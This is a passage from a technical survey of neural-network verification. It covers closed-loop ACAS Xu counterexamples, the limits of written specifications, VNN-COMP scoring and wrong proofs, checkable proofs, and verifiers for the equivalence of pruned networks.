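2. Run the network on every grid cell that these states touch, and discard the cells where it gives a different advisory.
3. Repeat from the remaining states until none are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the encounter begins.

If every piece runs out of earlier states, the system with rounded inputs is safe. If some chain reaches the beginning of an encounter, Bak and Tran replay that encounter on the original networks without rounding. A collision in the replay is a real counterexample. If the replay has no collision, they make the grid finer and try again, much as branch and bound splits a neuron after a spurious counterexample.

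The assumptions favored the system: sensors were perfect, the ownship followed each advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. The search still found real counterexamples, usually in less than a minute.

In one case, a fast intruder approaches from behind at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second and the intruder at 1,100, and they start 61,462 feet apart. If both held their course, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart, by a straight-line calculation from the published starting state. When they are 54,540 feet apart, the network advises a weak right turn. It continues to advise right turns every second, and these bring the ownship back into the intruder's path. After 61 seconds the aircraft are 254 feet apart, a near collision that would not have happened without the system.

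Another counterexample involves a slower intruder, at 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right as the intruder crosses the line directly behind the ownship and θ jumps from −π to π. The two values describe the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

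Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same assumptions. Batches averaged about 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when they started at different altitudes and were converging. In 150 million converging encounters, no collision involved an ownship faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

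The system with rounded inputs was proved safe for a narrower range of speeds, with the ownship flying at 1,000 feet per second or more. The proof took 32 minutes and required checking 3.7 million cases. The proof does not cover the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs, and it checks for collisions only once per second.

The counterexamples concern an early prototype, so they do not show that any aircraft now flying has this fault, and many involve a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder. Bak and Tran did not run the lookup table on the same encounters, so we cannot tell how many of the collisions come from the compression. In one case, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft still collided because the ownship was too slow. A network that copied the table perfectly could well fail in the same encounter. Bak and Tran suggest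 extending the range, which would probably require retraining.

### Who writes the specification

A verifier cannot supply the requirements it checks, so someone who understands collision avoidance has to decide what counts as distant, which advisories are acceptable, and on which networks each property should hold. The Reluplex team had this knowledge because two of its members, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on the compression. Even so, the team's properties were too strict in one place and left important things out elsewhere.

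Reluplex found violations of Property 2 on 35 of 36 networks, but the developers examined this behavior and judged it acceptable. The networks strongly favor repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder is far away. The counterexamples were correct, but the property was too strict, and recognizing this required knowing what the system was supposed to do.

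The choice of networks matters in the same way. Katz and colleagues did not check properties 3 and 4 on the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until vertical separation is lost. They don't give a reason, but with that much time left, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advisory. The competition checks both properties on these networks anyway, which makes sense for comparing tools. But a violation there, or of property 2, does not show that the aircraft system is faulty.

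Omissions from the list of properties are harder to notice because a successful proof does not reveal them. Property 1 holds on all 45 networks and property 3 on all 42 that Katz and colleagues tested, yet the system still steers an aircraft into a collision. Simulation, comparison with the table, and closed-loop analysis provided the evidence that the list was incomplete.

Once someone has found a gap, they can often write the missing property. For the jump in θ, the property could require the same advisory at −π and π when the other inputs are equal. None of the ten properties includes this requirement, and it doesn't fit their form because it compares two runs of the network. A verifier could check it with two copies of the network side by side, much like the product network used for equivalence.

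A closed-loop specification needs fewer such details, since "the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" covers every advisory at once. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed the closed-loop problem as a benchmark for other tools. A closed-loop specification must still state how the intruder may fly, how quickly the ownship responds and how wrong the sensors can be. No system can avoid a faster intruder that maneuvers to cause a collision, so whoever writes the proof has to decide which intruders to exclude.

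## Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts in the verification competition (VNN-COMP)

ACAS Xu is one of the benchmarks in VNN-COMP, which has compared verification tools on a shared set of queries every year since 2020. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a group of related queries. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it.

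The organizers set the file formats (ONNX for networks, VNN-LIB for properties) and run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each team chooses between a machine with many processor cores and one with a graphics processor (GPU). Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limits for its queries, but these may total at most six hours. So ACAS Xu, with 186 queries, allows 116 seconds per query, while safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers with 1,080 queries, allows 20. Whether a query times out therefore depends partly on how many other queries are in its benchmark.

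### What the scoring rewards

A correct proof earns 10 points, and so does a correct counterexample. A wrong answer costs 150 points. A timeout, a crash or an "unknown" scores 0. If a tool's answer is right with probability p, giving it earns on average

10p − 150(1 − p),

which is positive only when p is above 0.9375. A tool that is 90% sure does better to leave the query open. The organizers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080.

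VNN-COMP penalizes a wrong proof and a wrong counterexample equally. Outside the competition, a wrong proof is usually worse, because it can lead someone to deploy a faulty network, whereas anyone who runs the network on an invalid counterexample discovers the mistake immediately.

### How much the tools settled

The table gives the 2025 results of the three highest-ranked tools on three benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, from a team led from the University of Illinois, computes linear bounds on a GPU and combines them with branch and bound. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses methods from Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers. PyRAT uses zonotopes.

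| Benchmark | Tool | Proved | Refuted | Penalized | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186 queries) | α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| | NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| | PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | α,β-CROWN | 100 | 29 | 0 | 71 |
| | NeuralSAT | 87 | 25 | 4 | 84 |
| | PyRAT | 61 | 25 | 0 | 114 |
| ViT (200) | α,β-CROWN | 125 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| | NeuralSAT | 67 | 0 | 0 | 133 |
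| | PyRAT | 83 | 0 | 0 | 117 |

The CIFAR-100 benchmark tests the local robustness of two networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. The ViT benchmark tests the local robustness of two small vision transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because their attention layers multiply computed values together. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers have about 70,000 parameters and the CIFAR-100 networks up to 3.8 million, yet α,β-CROWN left a similar share of queries unsettled in both benchmarks. It settled all 18 queries about a network with 138 million parameters, although some of those queries allowed only a single pixel to change.

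The number of unsettled queries also depends on how the proposers chose the queries. For both image benchmarks, they removed queries that a basic bound computation could prove. For ViT, they also removed most queries for which an adversarial attack found a counterexample, so the zeros in that column are not evidence that the transformers are unusually robust.

In 2026 the competition grew to 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks and 13 tools. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN won again, proving 1,982 of the 3,373 regular queries and refuting 1,182, which settled 94% of them. On CIFAR-100 it left 40 queries unsettled, down from 71. This comparison is only rough, because the organizers still list benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year among their ideas for the future. α,β-CROWN also settled 38 of 60 queries in a new set about image classifiers, which the proposer selected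 to include very hard ones.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 regular queries without penalty. Its two developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write it over two months. Anyone can check its 1,161 counterexamples without trusting that code, but its 1,947 proofs are only as reliable as the code.

### Checking a counterexample

To check a counterexample, the organizers run the network on the reported input and ignore whatever output the tool itself reported.

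Even a simple check of a counterexample can depend on the hardware. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, because the machines rounded differently. If the limit is 1.05, for example, one machine might compute 1.0500004 and another 1.0499998.

They therefore scored the competition twice, once exactly and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. With the tolerance, NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, dropped from fifth to sixth place overall. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 proofs and came first under exact scoring, but it came last with the tolerance because 19 of those proofs conflicted with accepted counterexamples. NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, though Kaulen and colleagues do not say whether that method produced those 19 proofs.

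A tolerance can also penalize a correct proof. If a network's true maximum is 1.0499995, a proof that it satisfies the limit of 1.05 is correct. But with a tolerance of one millionth, the input that reaches this maximum still counts as a counterexample. PyRAT lost first place on another benchmark because of two queries on which the two scoring rules disagreed, so its proofs for those queries may have been correct.

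The 2026 rules treat exact violations and near misses differently. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed region, and the organizers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts, and any tool that reported a proof gets a penalty. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample cannot be used against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The fixed environment also rounds numbers, so results very close to the limit still depend on its details.

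### Wrong proofs

The organizers usually learn that a proof is wrong only when another tool finds a counterexample to the same property. If no tool does, the wrong proof earns 10 points, the same as a correct one. The proposers of the ViT benchmark warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, because they removed most of the queries with counterexamples.

Two benchmarks avoid this problem by using queries whose answers are known in advance. In SAT ReLU, each network encodes a logic formula that the benchmark's proposer generated with a known answer. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them, and in 2025 all 50 of its queries had one. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of the queries and CORA, a zonotope-based tool from the Technical University of Munich, reported proofs for 18. Under exact scoring, the organizers credited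 both the 30 proofs and the 50 counterexamples, although they contradicted each other. Scoring with the tolerance exposed the conflict, and CORA's result fell from 180 points to −2,700.

Some wrong proofs come from the method itself. SobolBox, from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples the network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports a proof if the range between them contains no violation. The true range can be wider, and the tool's developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". On safeNLP with the small tolerance, SobolBox received 403 penalties and ended with −54,170 points.

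Other wrong proofs come from programming errors or from rounding inside the verifier. Guarding against rounding errors takes time, and it is harder when the verifier uses a GPU for speed. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for computations on a CPU.

A high number of penalties does not always mean wrong proofs. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties in 2026, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted counterexamples as the tool wrote them out. A user would notice such a bug the first time they replayed a counterexample.

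### Proofs that another program can check

Running the network once cannot confirm a proof, because the proof covers infinitely many inputs. The verifier itself is usually too complex to prove correct. However, it can record the steps of its proof so that a much simpler program can check them.

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work with tree-shaped proofs that repeat the splits of the search. The checker confirms that each split covers both cases of a ReLU, then that each leaf, where the search stopped, contains no counterexample.

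At a leaf, a contradiction between linear conditions completes the proof. The proof gives a list of weights for adding up the network's equations, and the resulting sum must be impossible under the known bounds. The paper's toy network has the output y = f₂ + 2f₃, where f₂ and f₃ are the outputs of two ReLUs, and a counterexample would need y ≤ −1. Rearranged, the equation is

f₂ + 2f₃ − y = 0.

But f₂ and f₃ are never negative and −y would be at least 1, so the left-hand side would be at least 1. Therefore, no counterexample exists. This proof needs one equation and no splits. A proof for a real network may need a long list of weights at each of many leaves, but the checker still only has to multiply, add and compare. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever linear conditions of this kind contradict each other.

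These proofs become very large because the verifier also records every bound it tightens. For instance, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, the verifier can lower the upper bound on its input from 7 to 5. Each such step needs its own proof, and many are unnecessary. When the search closes a leaf, the method of Isac and colleagues traces the bounds used in the contradiction back to the steps that produced them. It then traces the bounds used in those steps in the same way, and deletes any steps it doesn't reach. A further pass looks for smaller sets of steps that are still sufficient.

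The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It increased the verifier's running time by 7% to 20%.

A checked proof protects against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, though the user still has to trust the checker and the translation of the network into equations. It does not cover rounding in the deployed network, because the equations describe exact arithmetic. The method also applies to equivalence, since the product network of two ReLU networks is a ReLU network. VNN-COMP does not yet require checkable proofs, which Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both call a longer-term goal.

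### Queries about two networks

The 2025 competition used VNN-LIB 1.0, so each query could refer to only one network. One regular benchmark, LinearizeNN, still came close to an ε-equivalence check by testing whether a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays within set distances of a simpler linear model. To express this, the proposers had to add layers that carry the inputs through to the output. Six tools settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The network has only four inputs, which makes the queries easier to settle.

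Version 2.0 of the format, which Matthew Daggitt announced on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025, removes this limit. An equivalence query can declare f and g, constrain their inputs to be equal, and constrain their outputs to differ by more than ε. In 2026 every regular benchmark came in both versions, and four extended benchmarks came only in the new one. One of these four, isomorphic_acasxu_2026, has 50 queries. Its name suggests that it compares ACAS Xu networks, but Ladner and colleagues do not describe it.

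A counterexample to equivalence should be checked by running each network in the arithmetic it will use in deployment. A reference network may use 32-bit floating point while its quantized copy uses 8-bit integers and rounds the input first. Both networks should then receive the same sensor reading, taken before that rounding. Running both in 32-bit arithmetic would hide part of the difference the check is supposed to measure. A fixed software environment makes the competition's replays repeatable, but a manufacturer needs to replay the input on the device that will run the compressed network.

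Rounding matters more as ε gets smaller. The 0.0001 that the 2026 rules allow is negligible next to a tolerance of 0.05 but would be half of a tolerance of 0.0002. In a Top-1 check, rounding alone can change the chosen class if the two best scores are nearly tied.

Identifying which network is at fault requires another source, such as a written property, a correct label or, for ACAS Xu, the lookup table. In the two-neuron example, the limit is 1.05, and ε can be set to 0.05. If the reference has weights of 1.00 and the copy has weights of 1.10, x = 1 is a counterexample to equivalence and the copy exceeds the limit. If the reference has weights of 1.20 and the copy 1.00, the reference exceeds the limit. If the reference has weights of 1.00 and the copy 0.90, the networks still disagree by 0.10, but both are within the limit.

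The tolerance ε determines whether the disagreement matters. In the last case, raising ε to 0.10 removes the counterexample without changing either network. It is best to derive ε from the reference network's margin, or from the error the application can tolerate, before running the check. Raising it afterwards until the proof succeeds gives a weaker result, which may no longer be enough to show safety. The counterexample is still useful because it refutes equivalence at every tolerance below 0.10, and developers can also use such inputs to decide how finely to quantize.

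### What a timeout leaves

Since counterexamples often turn up quickly, it is tempting to treat a long search without one as a sign that the property holds. The benchmarks with known answers show why this is unsafe. On SAT ReLU in 2025, PyRAT left 41 of the 100 queries unsettled, and the property was true in all 41. On SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT left 8 of 50 unsettled, and the property was false in all 8. (The published tables do not separate timeouts from crashes and "unknown".)

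A tool can also prove a property of one network but time out on the same property of an equivalent network. The Relusplitter benchmark includes networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. A property holds for the rewritten network exactly when it holds for the original, but it is harder to verify for the rewritten one.

This makes it risky to compare two networks by how often a verifier succeeds. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two image classifiers with the same design, one wider than the other, on 10,000 test pictures with up to 1,000 seconds for each:

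| | Correct and proved robust | Timeout | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the proofs, since any number of the unsettled cases could be robust. The ranges overlap, so either network could be more robust. A compressed network could likewise appear safer than its reference only because it is easier to verify.

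The competition gives no points for partial results, but they can still be useful. If the verifier divides the input region into smaller ranges, each range it proves safe stays proved, as happened with one of the ACAS Xu properties. Splitting on neurons is less convenient because it produces pieces such as "all inputs for which neuron 17 is active", which an engineer cannot easily turn into operating limits.

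A proof of local robustness at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, and a counterexample also holds at every larger one. The traffic-sign benchmark tests each picture at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. If a tool finds a counterexample at radius 1, it refutes all five queries. If it proves robustness at radius 1 and times out at 3, the picture is known to be safe from changes of up to 1. In 2025, α,β-CROWN refuted 43 of the benchmark's 45 queries and proved none.

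An equivalence run that fails to prove a tolerance of 0.05 may still prove that the networks differ by at most 0.08 across the whole region, including the pieces it left unsettled. The networks are then 0.08-equivalent. If the search also found an input where they differ by 0.03, the largest difference lies between 0.03 and 0.08. By the transfer rule, the 0.08 bound still proves that the compressed network stays below an output limit if the reference network stays at least 0.08 below it.

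## Pruned networks: proving that outputs stay within a tolerance

A pruned network keeps most of the reference network's weights, so at most neurons the two networks compute nearly the same value. A general verifier that works on the product network makes little use of this similarity. Since 2020, several groups have built verifiers specifically for ε-equivalence. These tools differ mainly in whether they compare the two networks only at the final outputs or after every layer.

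### One optimization problem for both networks

MILPEquiv, which Kleine Büning and two co-authors published in 2020, turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here the whole-number variables act as switches for the ReLUs. In the standard encoding, a ReLU with input z between l and u and output y gets a switch a, which is 0 or 1, and four constraints:

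y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. Both networks share input variables, and the solver looks for the largest difference between their outputs, along with the input that produces it.

For the two-neuron network f and its copy with weights 1.04, the program has four switches. A solver typically starts by letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. At x = 0, each of the copy's neurons can then output up to 0.52, although both actually output 0, so the first bound on the difference is 1.04. The solver must fix switches at 0 or 1 to lower the bound to the true maximum of 0.04.

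Each extra switch can double the number of combinations. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* reports that MILPEquiv works well on small instances, such as a pair of digit classifiers with 64 input pixels and a total of 84 ReLUs. But the encoding accepts networks with quite different structures, and it can compute the largest radius around a data point within which the two networks stay equivalent.

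### Through one network, then through the other

NNEquiv, the tool from the same paper, first sends sets of inputs through the reference network. It represents them as star sets, which resemble zonotopes except that the noise terms must also satisfy linear constraints. When a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative within a set, NNEquiv can split the set where that input is zero and add the matching constraint to each part. Once a part reaches the output, NNEquiv sends the corresponding inputs through the second network, where it may split them further. Both outputs are then linear functions of the same noise terms, so NNEquiv can subtract them exactly.

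In the two-neuron example, f splits the region at x = 0. On the right half, f outputs x and the copy outputs 1.04x, so the difference is −0.04x. On the left half, the difference is 0.04x. The largest absolute difference is 0.04.

The number of parts can grow exponentially. An early version of NNEquiv that cut at every bend took 54,390 seconds on nine benchmark problems, while a later version took 2,489 seconds. The later version approximates the ReLUs, as zonotopes do, and cuts only when the approximation is too loose. It cuts at the first unstable ReLU because later ones may appear unstable only as a result of earlier approximations, and cutting at those would achieve nothing.

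### Comparing neuron by neuron

Differential verification compares two networks from the first layer onward, which avoids much of the error that comes from computing each network's output range separately and then subtracting. The tool *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) pairs each neuron in one network with its counterpart in the other and carries bounds on their difference forward layer by layer.

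The first test was to prove that a network is equivalent to itself. Of the existing tools, DeepPoly could not prove this given any amount of time, and ReluVal timed out after several hours. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second because every difference is zero from the start. On 842 properties of networks for collision avoidance, digit recognition and activity recognition, ReluDiff proved 745, and no other tool proved more than 413.

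When its bound on the output difference exceeds ε, ReluDiff tests a fixed number of sample inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it splits the range of the input that seems to affect the difference most and repeats the analysis on each half.

ReluDiff loses accuracy at unstable ReLUs. Let Δ be the difference between the inputs of two paired ReLUs. The difference between their outputs lies between 0 and Δ, because a ReLU cannot widen or reverse a gap. At an unstable ReLU, ReluDiff often keeps only the lowest and highest possible values of the output difference, which discards its connection to the network's input. *NEURODIFF* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) replaces these two constants with bounds that increase with Δ. For example, if Δ lies between −d and d, the output difference lies between (Δ − d)/2 and (Δ + d)/2.

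NeuroDiff also gives the difference at selected neurons a symbol of its own, so that later layers can cancel part of the error. On a small network with two inputs between −2 and 2, whose copy has its weights rounded to whole numbers, each step tightens the result:

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Bounding each network separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
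| NeuroDiff, bounds that depend on Δ | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, with a new symbol as well | −1.65 to 1.18 |

Adding a symbol for every unstable neuron would be slow and can even reduce the benefit, so NeuroDiff uses heuristics to choose them.

### Differential zonotopes

Zonotopes handle this more systematically, since every approximated ReLU adds a noise term that later layers can cancel. VeryDiff, the tool by Teuber and colleagues, computes three zonotopes at each layer, one for each network's values and one for the difference between them. The three share noise terms. The difference starts at zero because both networks receive the same input.

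Suppose the values entering a layer are x in the first network and y in the second, with Δ = x − y. The layer computes W₁x + b₁ in the first network and W₂y + b₂ in the second. The new difference is

W₁x + b₁ − (W₂y + b₂) = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)y + (b₁ − b₂).

The first term passes the difference from the previous layer through the current one. The second is the effect of the changed weights on the values in the second network, and the third is the change in the biases. If compression did not change a layer, only the first term remains. Zonotopes represent this step exactly.

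The ReLU step depends on the state of both neurons. In the table, a neuron is "on" if its input is positive throughout the region and "off" if its input is negative throughout. The symbols x, y and Δ refer to the inputs of one pair of ReLUs.

| First network | Second network | New difference |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | on | Δ |
| on | off | x |
| off | on | −y |
| unstable | off | the approximated ReLU(x) |
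| off | unstable | minus the approximated ReLU(y) |
| unstable | on | Δ plus an approximation of ReLU(−x) |
| on | unstable | Δ minus an approximation of ReLU(−y) |
| unstable | unstable | a band that contains both 0 and Δ |

The first six cases need no new noise term, although two of them reuse an approximation that VeryDiff has already made for one of the networks. The next two use the identity ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x). If x is unstable and y is on, the output difference is ReLU(x) − y = Δ + ReLU(−x), so only ReLU(−x) needs approximating. This term is small if x falls only slightly below zero.

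When both neurons are unstable and Δ lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the band is

λ(Δ − l) − μ ± μ, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = max(−l, u)/2.

The height of this band is the larger of −l and u, so it depends on how far apart the two networks are at that neuron. The band for a single ReLU depends on how much the neuron's own value varies, which is usually much more than the difference between the networks.

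### The step on the two-neuron network

Take f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and the copy g with weights 1.04 and −1.04, for x between −1 and 1, without splitting the region. All four ReLUs are unstable. With separate zonotopes, the terms in x cancel within each network and leave

f: 0.5 + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ and g: 0.52 + 0.26e₃ + 0.26e₄.

Both output ranges are exact, but the two networks share no noise terms, so nothing cancels in the subtraction and the bound on the difference is 1.04.

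With a differential zonotope, the first hidden neurons differ by (1 − 1.04)x = −0.04x before the ReLU, and the second hidden neurons differ by 0.04x. Both differences lie between −0.04 and 0.04, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.02. After the ReLU they become

−0.02x + 0.02e₅ and 0.02x + 0.02e₆.

The output layer is the same in both networks and adds the two neurons. The terms in x cancel, leaving 0.02e₅ + 0.02e₆, which lies between −0.04 and 0.04. The bound of 0.04 equals the true largest difference. If only an interval of ±0.04 had been kept for each neuron, the terms in x could not have cancelled and the bound would have been 0.08.

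Checking this copy's safety directly is easy, because its zonotope shows that g never exceeds 1.04. This proves that the output is at most 1.05 without using f. But the same zonotope gives a bound on the difference between f and g that is 26 times too large. A verifier can therefore be accurate enough to prove a compressed network safe but far too inaccurate to prove that it stays close to the original.

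This copy has altered weights but no missing neurons. If pruning removes the second neuron instead, the copy is ReLU(x). The largest difference is 1, at x = −1, where f outputs 1 and the copy outputs 0. Separate zonotopes bound the difference by 1.5, because they approximate the surviving neuron twice and treat the two errors as unrelated. In the differential zonotope, the surviving neuron contributes nothing to the difference, since its weights have not changed. The removed neuron contributes its approximated output, between −0.5 and 1, so the bound is 1, which is again the true value.

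### How VeryDiff compares with other verifiers

Teuber and colleagues tested VeryDiff on two sets of pruned networks from earlier work. The first comes from the 45 ACAS Xu networks, with 5% to 30% of their neurons removed. The input regions come from Katz and colleagues' safety properties, and the tolerance is 0.05. The second uses an MNIST digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, with 5% of the neurons removed. The tolerance is 1.0, and each input region surrounds one of 100 reference images. Within a region, either every pixel may change by up to 3, 4, 5 or 6, or a chosen set of 15 to 24 pixels may take any value.

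Each tool ran on one processor thread with a two-minute limit per query. Teuber and colleagues dropped queries in which the center of the region was already a counterexample, leaving 306 queries for ACAS Xu and 701 for MNIST.

| Benchmark | Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (306 queries) | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 | 3 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 | 35 |
| | NNEquiv | 37 | 142 | 127 |
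| | MILPEquiv | 16 | 3 | 287 |
| MNIST (701) | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 | 287 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 | 416 |
| | NNEquiv | 0 | 103 | 598 |

MILPEquiv timed out so often on MNIST that its run was stopped after 400 queries, with 7 proofs and 28 counterexamples. Marabou, the fastest CPU-only verifier in VNN-COMP 2024, proved 110 ACAS Xu queries and 10 MNIST queries. It also returned 13 spurious counterexamples on queries that all the other tools had proved. Both α,β-CROWN and Marabou ran on product networks.

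NeuroDiff needed a separate comparison because its code checks only one chosen output. On this weaker property, VeryDiff produced 169 proofs for ACAS Xu and NeuroDiff produced 121. On a larger set of MNIST queries covering three networks, VeryDiff produced 457 proofs and NeuroDiff produced 410.

Half of the ACAS Xu queries were false. Removing 5% to 30% of the neurons often moves some output by more than 0.05 somewhere in the region. The share of false queries would be higher if the benchmark still included those that fail at the center. None of these counterexamples shows by itself that a pruned network is unsafe.

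The MNIST tolerance is loose. By the 2ε rule, it guarantees that both networks choose the same digit only where the original network's highest score exceeds every other score by more than 2. Teuber and colleagues found queries for which checking ε-equivalence and Top-1 equivalence gave different results.

Retraining a pruned network makes proofs harder because it changes the remaining weights too. Teuber and colleagues removed 21% or 51% of the weights from MNIST networks and trained them further. Although test accuracy fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point, VeryDiff, the best available tool, left most queries about whether the outputs stay within the tolerance unsettled. Out of 3,200 queries, it proved 484 and refuted 310, leaving about three quarters unresolved.

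### Why the better prover finds fewer disagreements

On MNIST, VeryDiff produced twice as many proofs as α,β-CROWN but found only slightly more than half as many counterexamples. NNEquiv produced no proofs but found 103 counterexamples.

A proof has to cover the whole region, so it depends on tight bounds, while finding a counterexample depends on which inputs the tool tries. Tight bounds help that search only indirectly, by ruling out parts of the region where no disagreement exists. α,β-CROWN runs adversarial attacks early on, which follow the slope of the output difference toward larger values. Teuber and colleagues suspect that these attacks explain its lead, and they leave adding them to VeryDiff for future work. VeryDiff refines its search by halving the range of one input at a time. With five inputs this soon produces small regions, but with 784 pixels, halving the range of one hardly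 narrows the search. VeryDiff also never splits on individual neurons, so it is not guaranteed to reach an answer even with unlimited time.

Running both VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN would settle at least 462 of the 701 queries, compared with 414 for VeryDiff alone. VeryDiff proved 352 queries and α,β-CROWN refuted 110, and these two sets cannot overlap because a true statement has no counterexample. Anyone checking a pruned network should therefore run an attack first and start the differential proof only if the attack fails.

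### Is a general verifier on a product network good enough?

In 2020, Paulsen and colleagues, the team behind ReluDiff, fed merged networks to existing tools, and the bounds on the difference grew very large every time. Habeeb and Prabhakar returned to this approach in 2024 with *Approximate Conformance Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. According to their abstract in the program of the NASA Formal Methods Symposium, *NFM 2024* (2024), they transform the two networks so that ε-equivalence becomes a question about which outputs a single network can reach. They then compare several existing tools on that question, along with other equivalence checkers, and identify the tools that suit the task.

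Reducing equivalence to a single-network query makes it possible to use general verifiers, which improve every year, partly because of VNN-COMP, instead of writing a new tool. Merging also puts few restrictions on the two networks. Habeeb and colleagues use it for their feedback-loop condition, in which the two controllers may even receive different inputs.

Teuber and colleagues reply that their experiments "conclusively" show that specialized tools are better for networks with similar weights. They did not run Habeeb and Prabhakar's implementation, reasoning that it relies on product networks, as their own α,β-CROWN runs did.

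The MNIST results support the use of differential zonotopes. VeryDiff was also run with them switched off, so that it subtracted the two networks' separate zonotopes. The number of MNIST proofs fell from 352 to 23, and the remaining proofs were all for smaller input regions. Everything else in the program stayed the same, so the loss must come from the missing difference bounds.

On ACAS Xu, however, VeryDiff completed 149 proofs without difference bounds and 150 with them. Its lead over α,β-CROWN there must therefore have another cause, perhaps that it processes more small regions per second. The two-neuron example suggests why difference bounds matter so little on this benchmark. If we split its region at x = 0, every ReLU stays either on or off throughout each half. Separate zonotopes then give 0.04 as well, because both networks' outputs depend only on the shared input. A verifier can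 make enough splits to get most of this benefit when a network has five inputs, but usually not when it has hundreds of pixels as input.

The test conditions also favored VeryDiff. α,β-CROWN is designed for a GPU but ran on one processor thread, and on MNIST it was set to spend 80% of its time tightening the bounds of individual neurons. Both general verifiers were 2024 versions. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved 175 of the MNIST queries, compared with 23 for VeryDiff with separate zonotopes, so better general techniques offset part of the disadvantage of using a product network.

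"Conclusively" is therefore too strong. A product network is a reasonable choice when the networks have few inputs or different structures. Difference bounds have a clear advantage for a lightly pruned network with many inputs. The two approaches may eventually merge, since Teuber and colleagues propose building difference bounds into general verifiers such as Marabou.

### What differential methods require

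The two networks need the same number of layers because the method compares them layer by layer. One could pad a shallower network with layers that pass values on unchanged, but the paired neurons would then compute largely unrelated values, so their differences would be large.

Every neuron needs a counterpart in the same layer of the other network. Pruning whole neurons breaks this pairing, and the usual remedy is to put the missing neurons back as dummies that always output zero. *SimCert* (2026), a method for certifying that compressed networks behave similarly to the originals, inserts a zero at the position of each removed neuron. The dummies add nothing to the next layer, so the padded network computes the same function as the pruned one. NeuroDiff does the same by setting all of a removed neuron's incoming weights to zero. Only the proof needs the dummies, so the deployed network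 can stay small.

The order of the neurons matters too. Suppose the copy of f has its two neurons swapped, with weights −1 and 1 instead of 1 and −1. It still computes the same function, but the first pair of neurons now differs by 2x and the second by −2x. The differential zonotope therefore bounds the output difference by 2, while separate zonotopes give a bound of 1. The true difference is zero. A pruned network keeps the original order, but a smaller network trained from scratch to imitate the original does not, so MILPEquiv, NNEquiv or a product network suits the latter better.

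Finally, the weights should not have changed much, since the term (W₁ − W₂)y adds a new difference at every layer. Teuber and colleagues measured this on small networks that classify rice grains. When the weight differences added up to less than 20, differential zonotopes were typically more than 100 times as fast as separate ones. The advantage shrank as the differences grew, whether from heavier pruning, longer retraining or pruning in more layers. It was also smaller with four hidden layers than with two, partly because approximation errors build up from layer to layer. Teuber and colleagues recommend making a network wider rather than deeper if its equivalence will be verified later.

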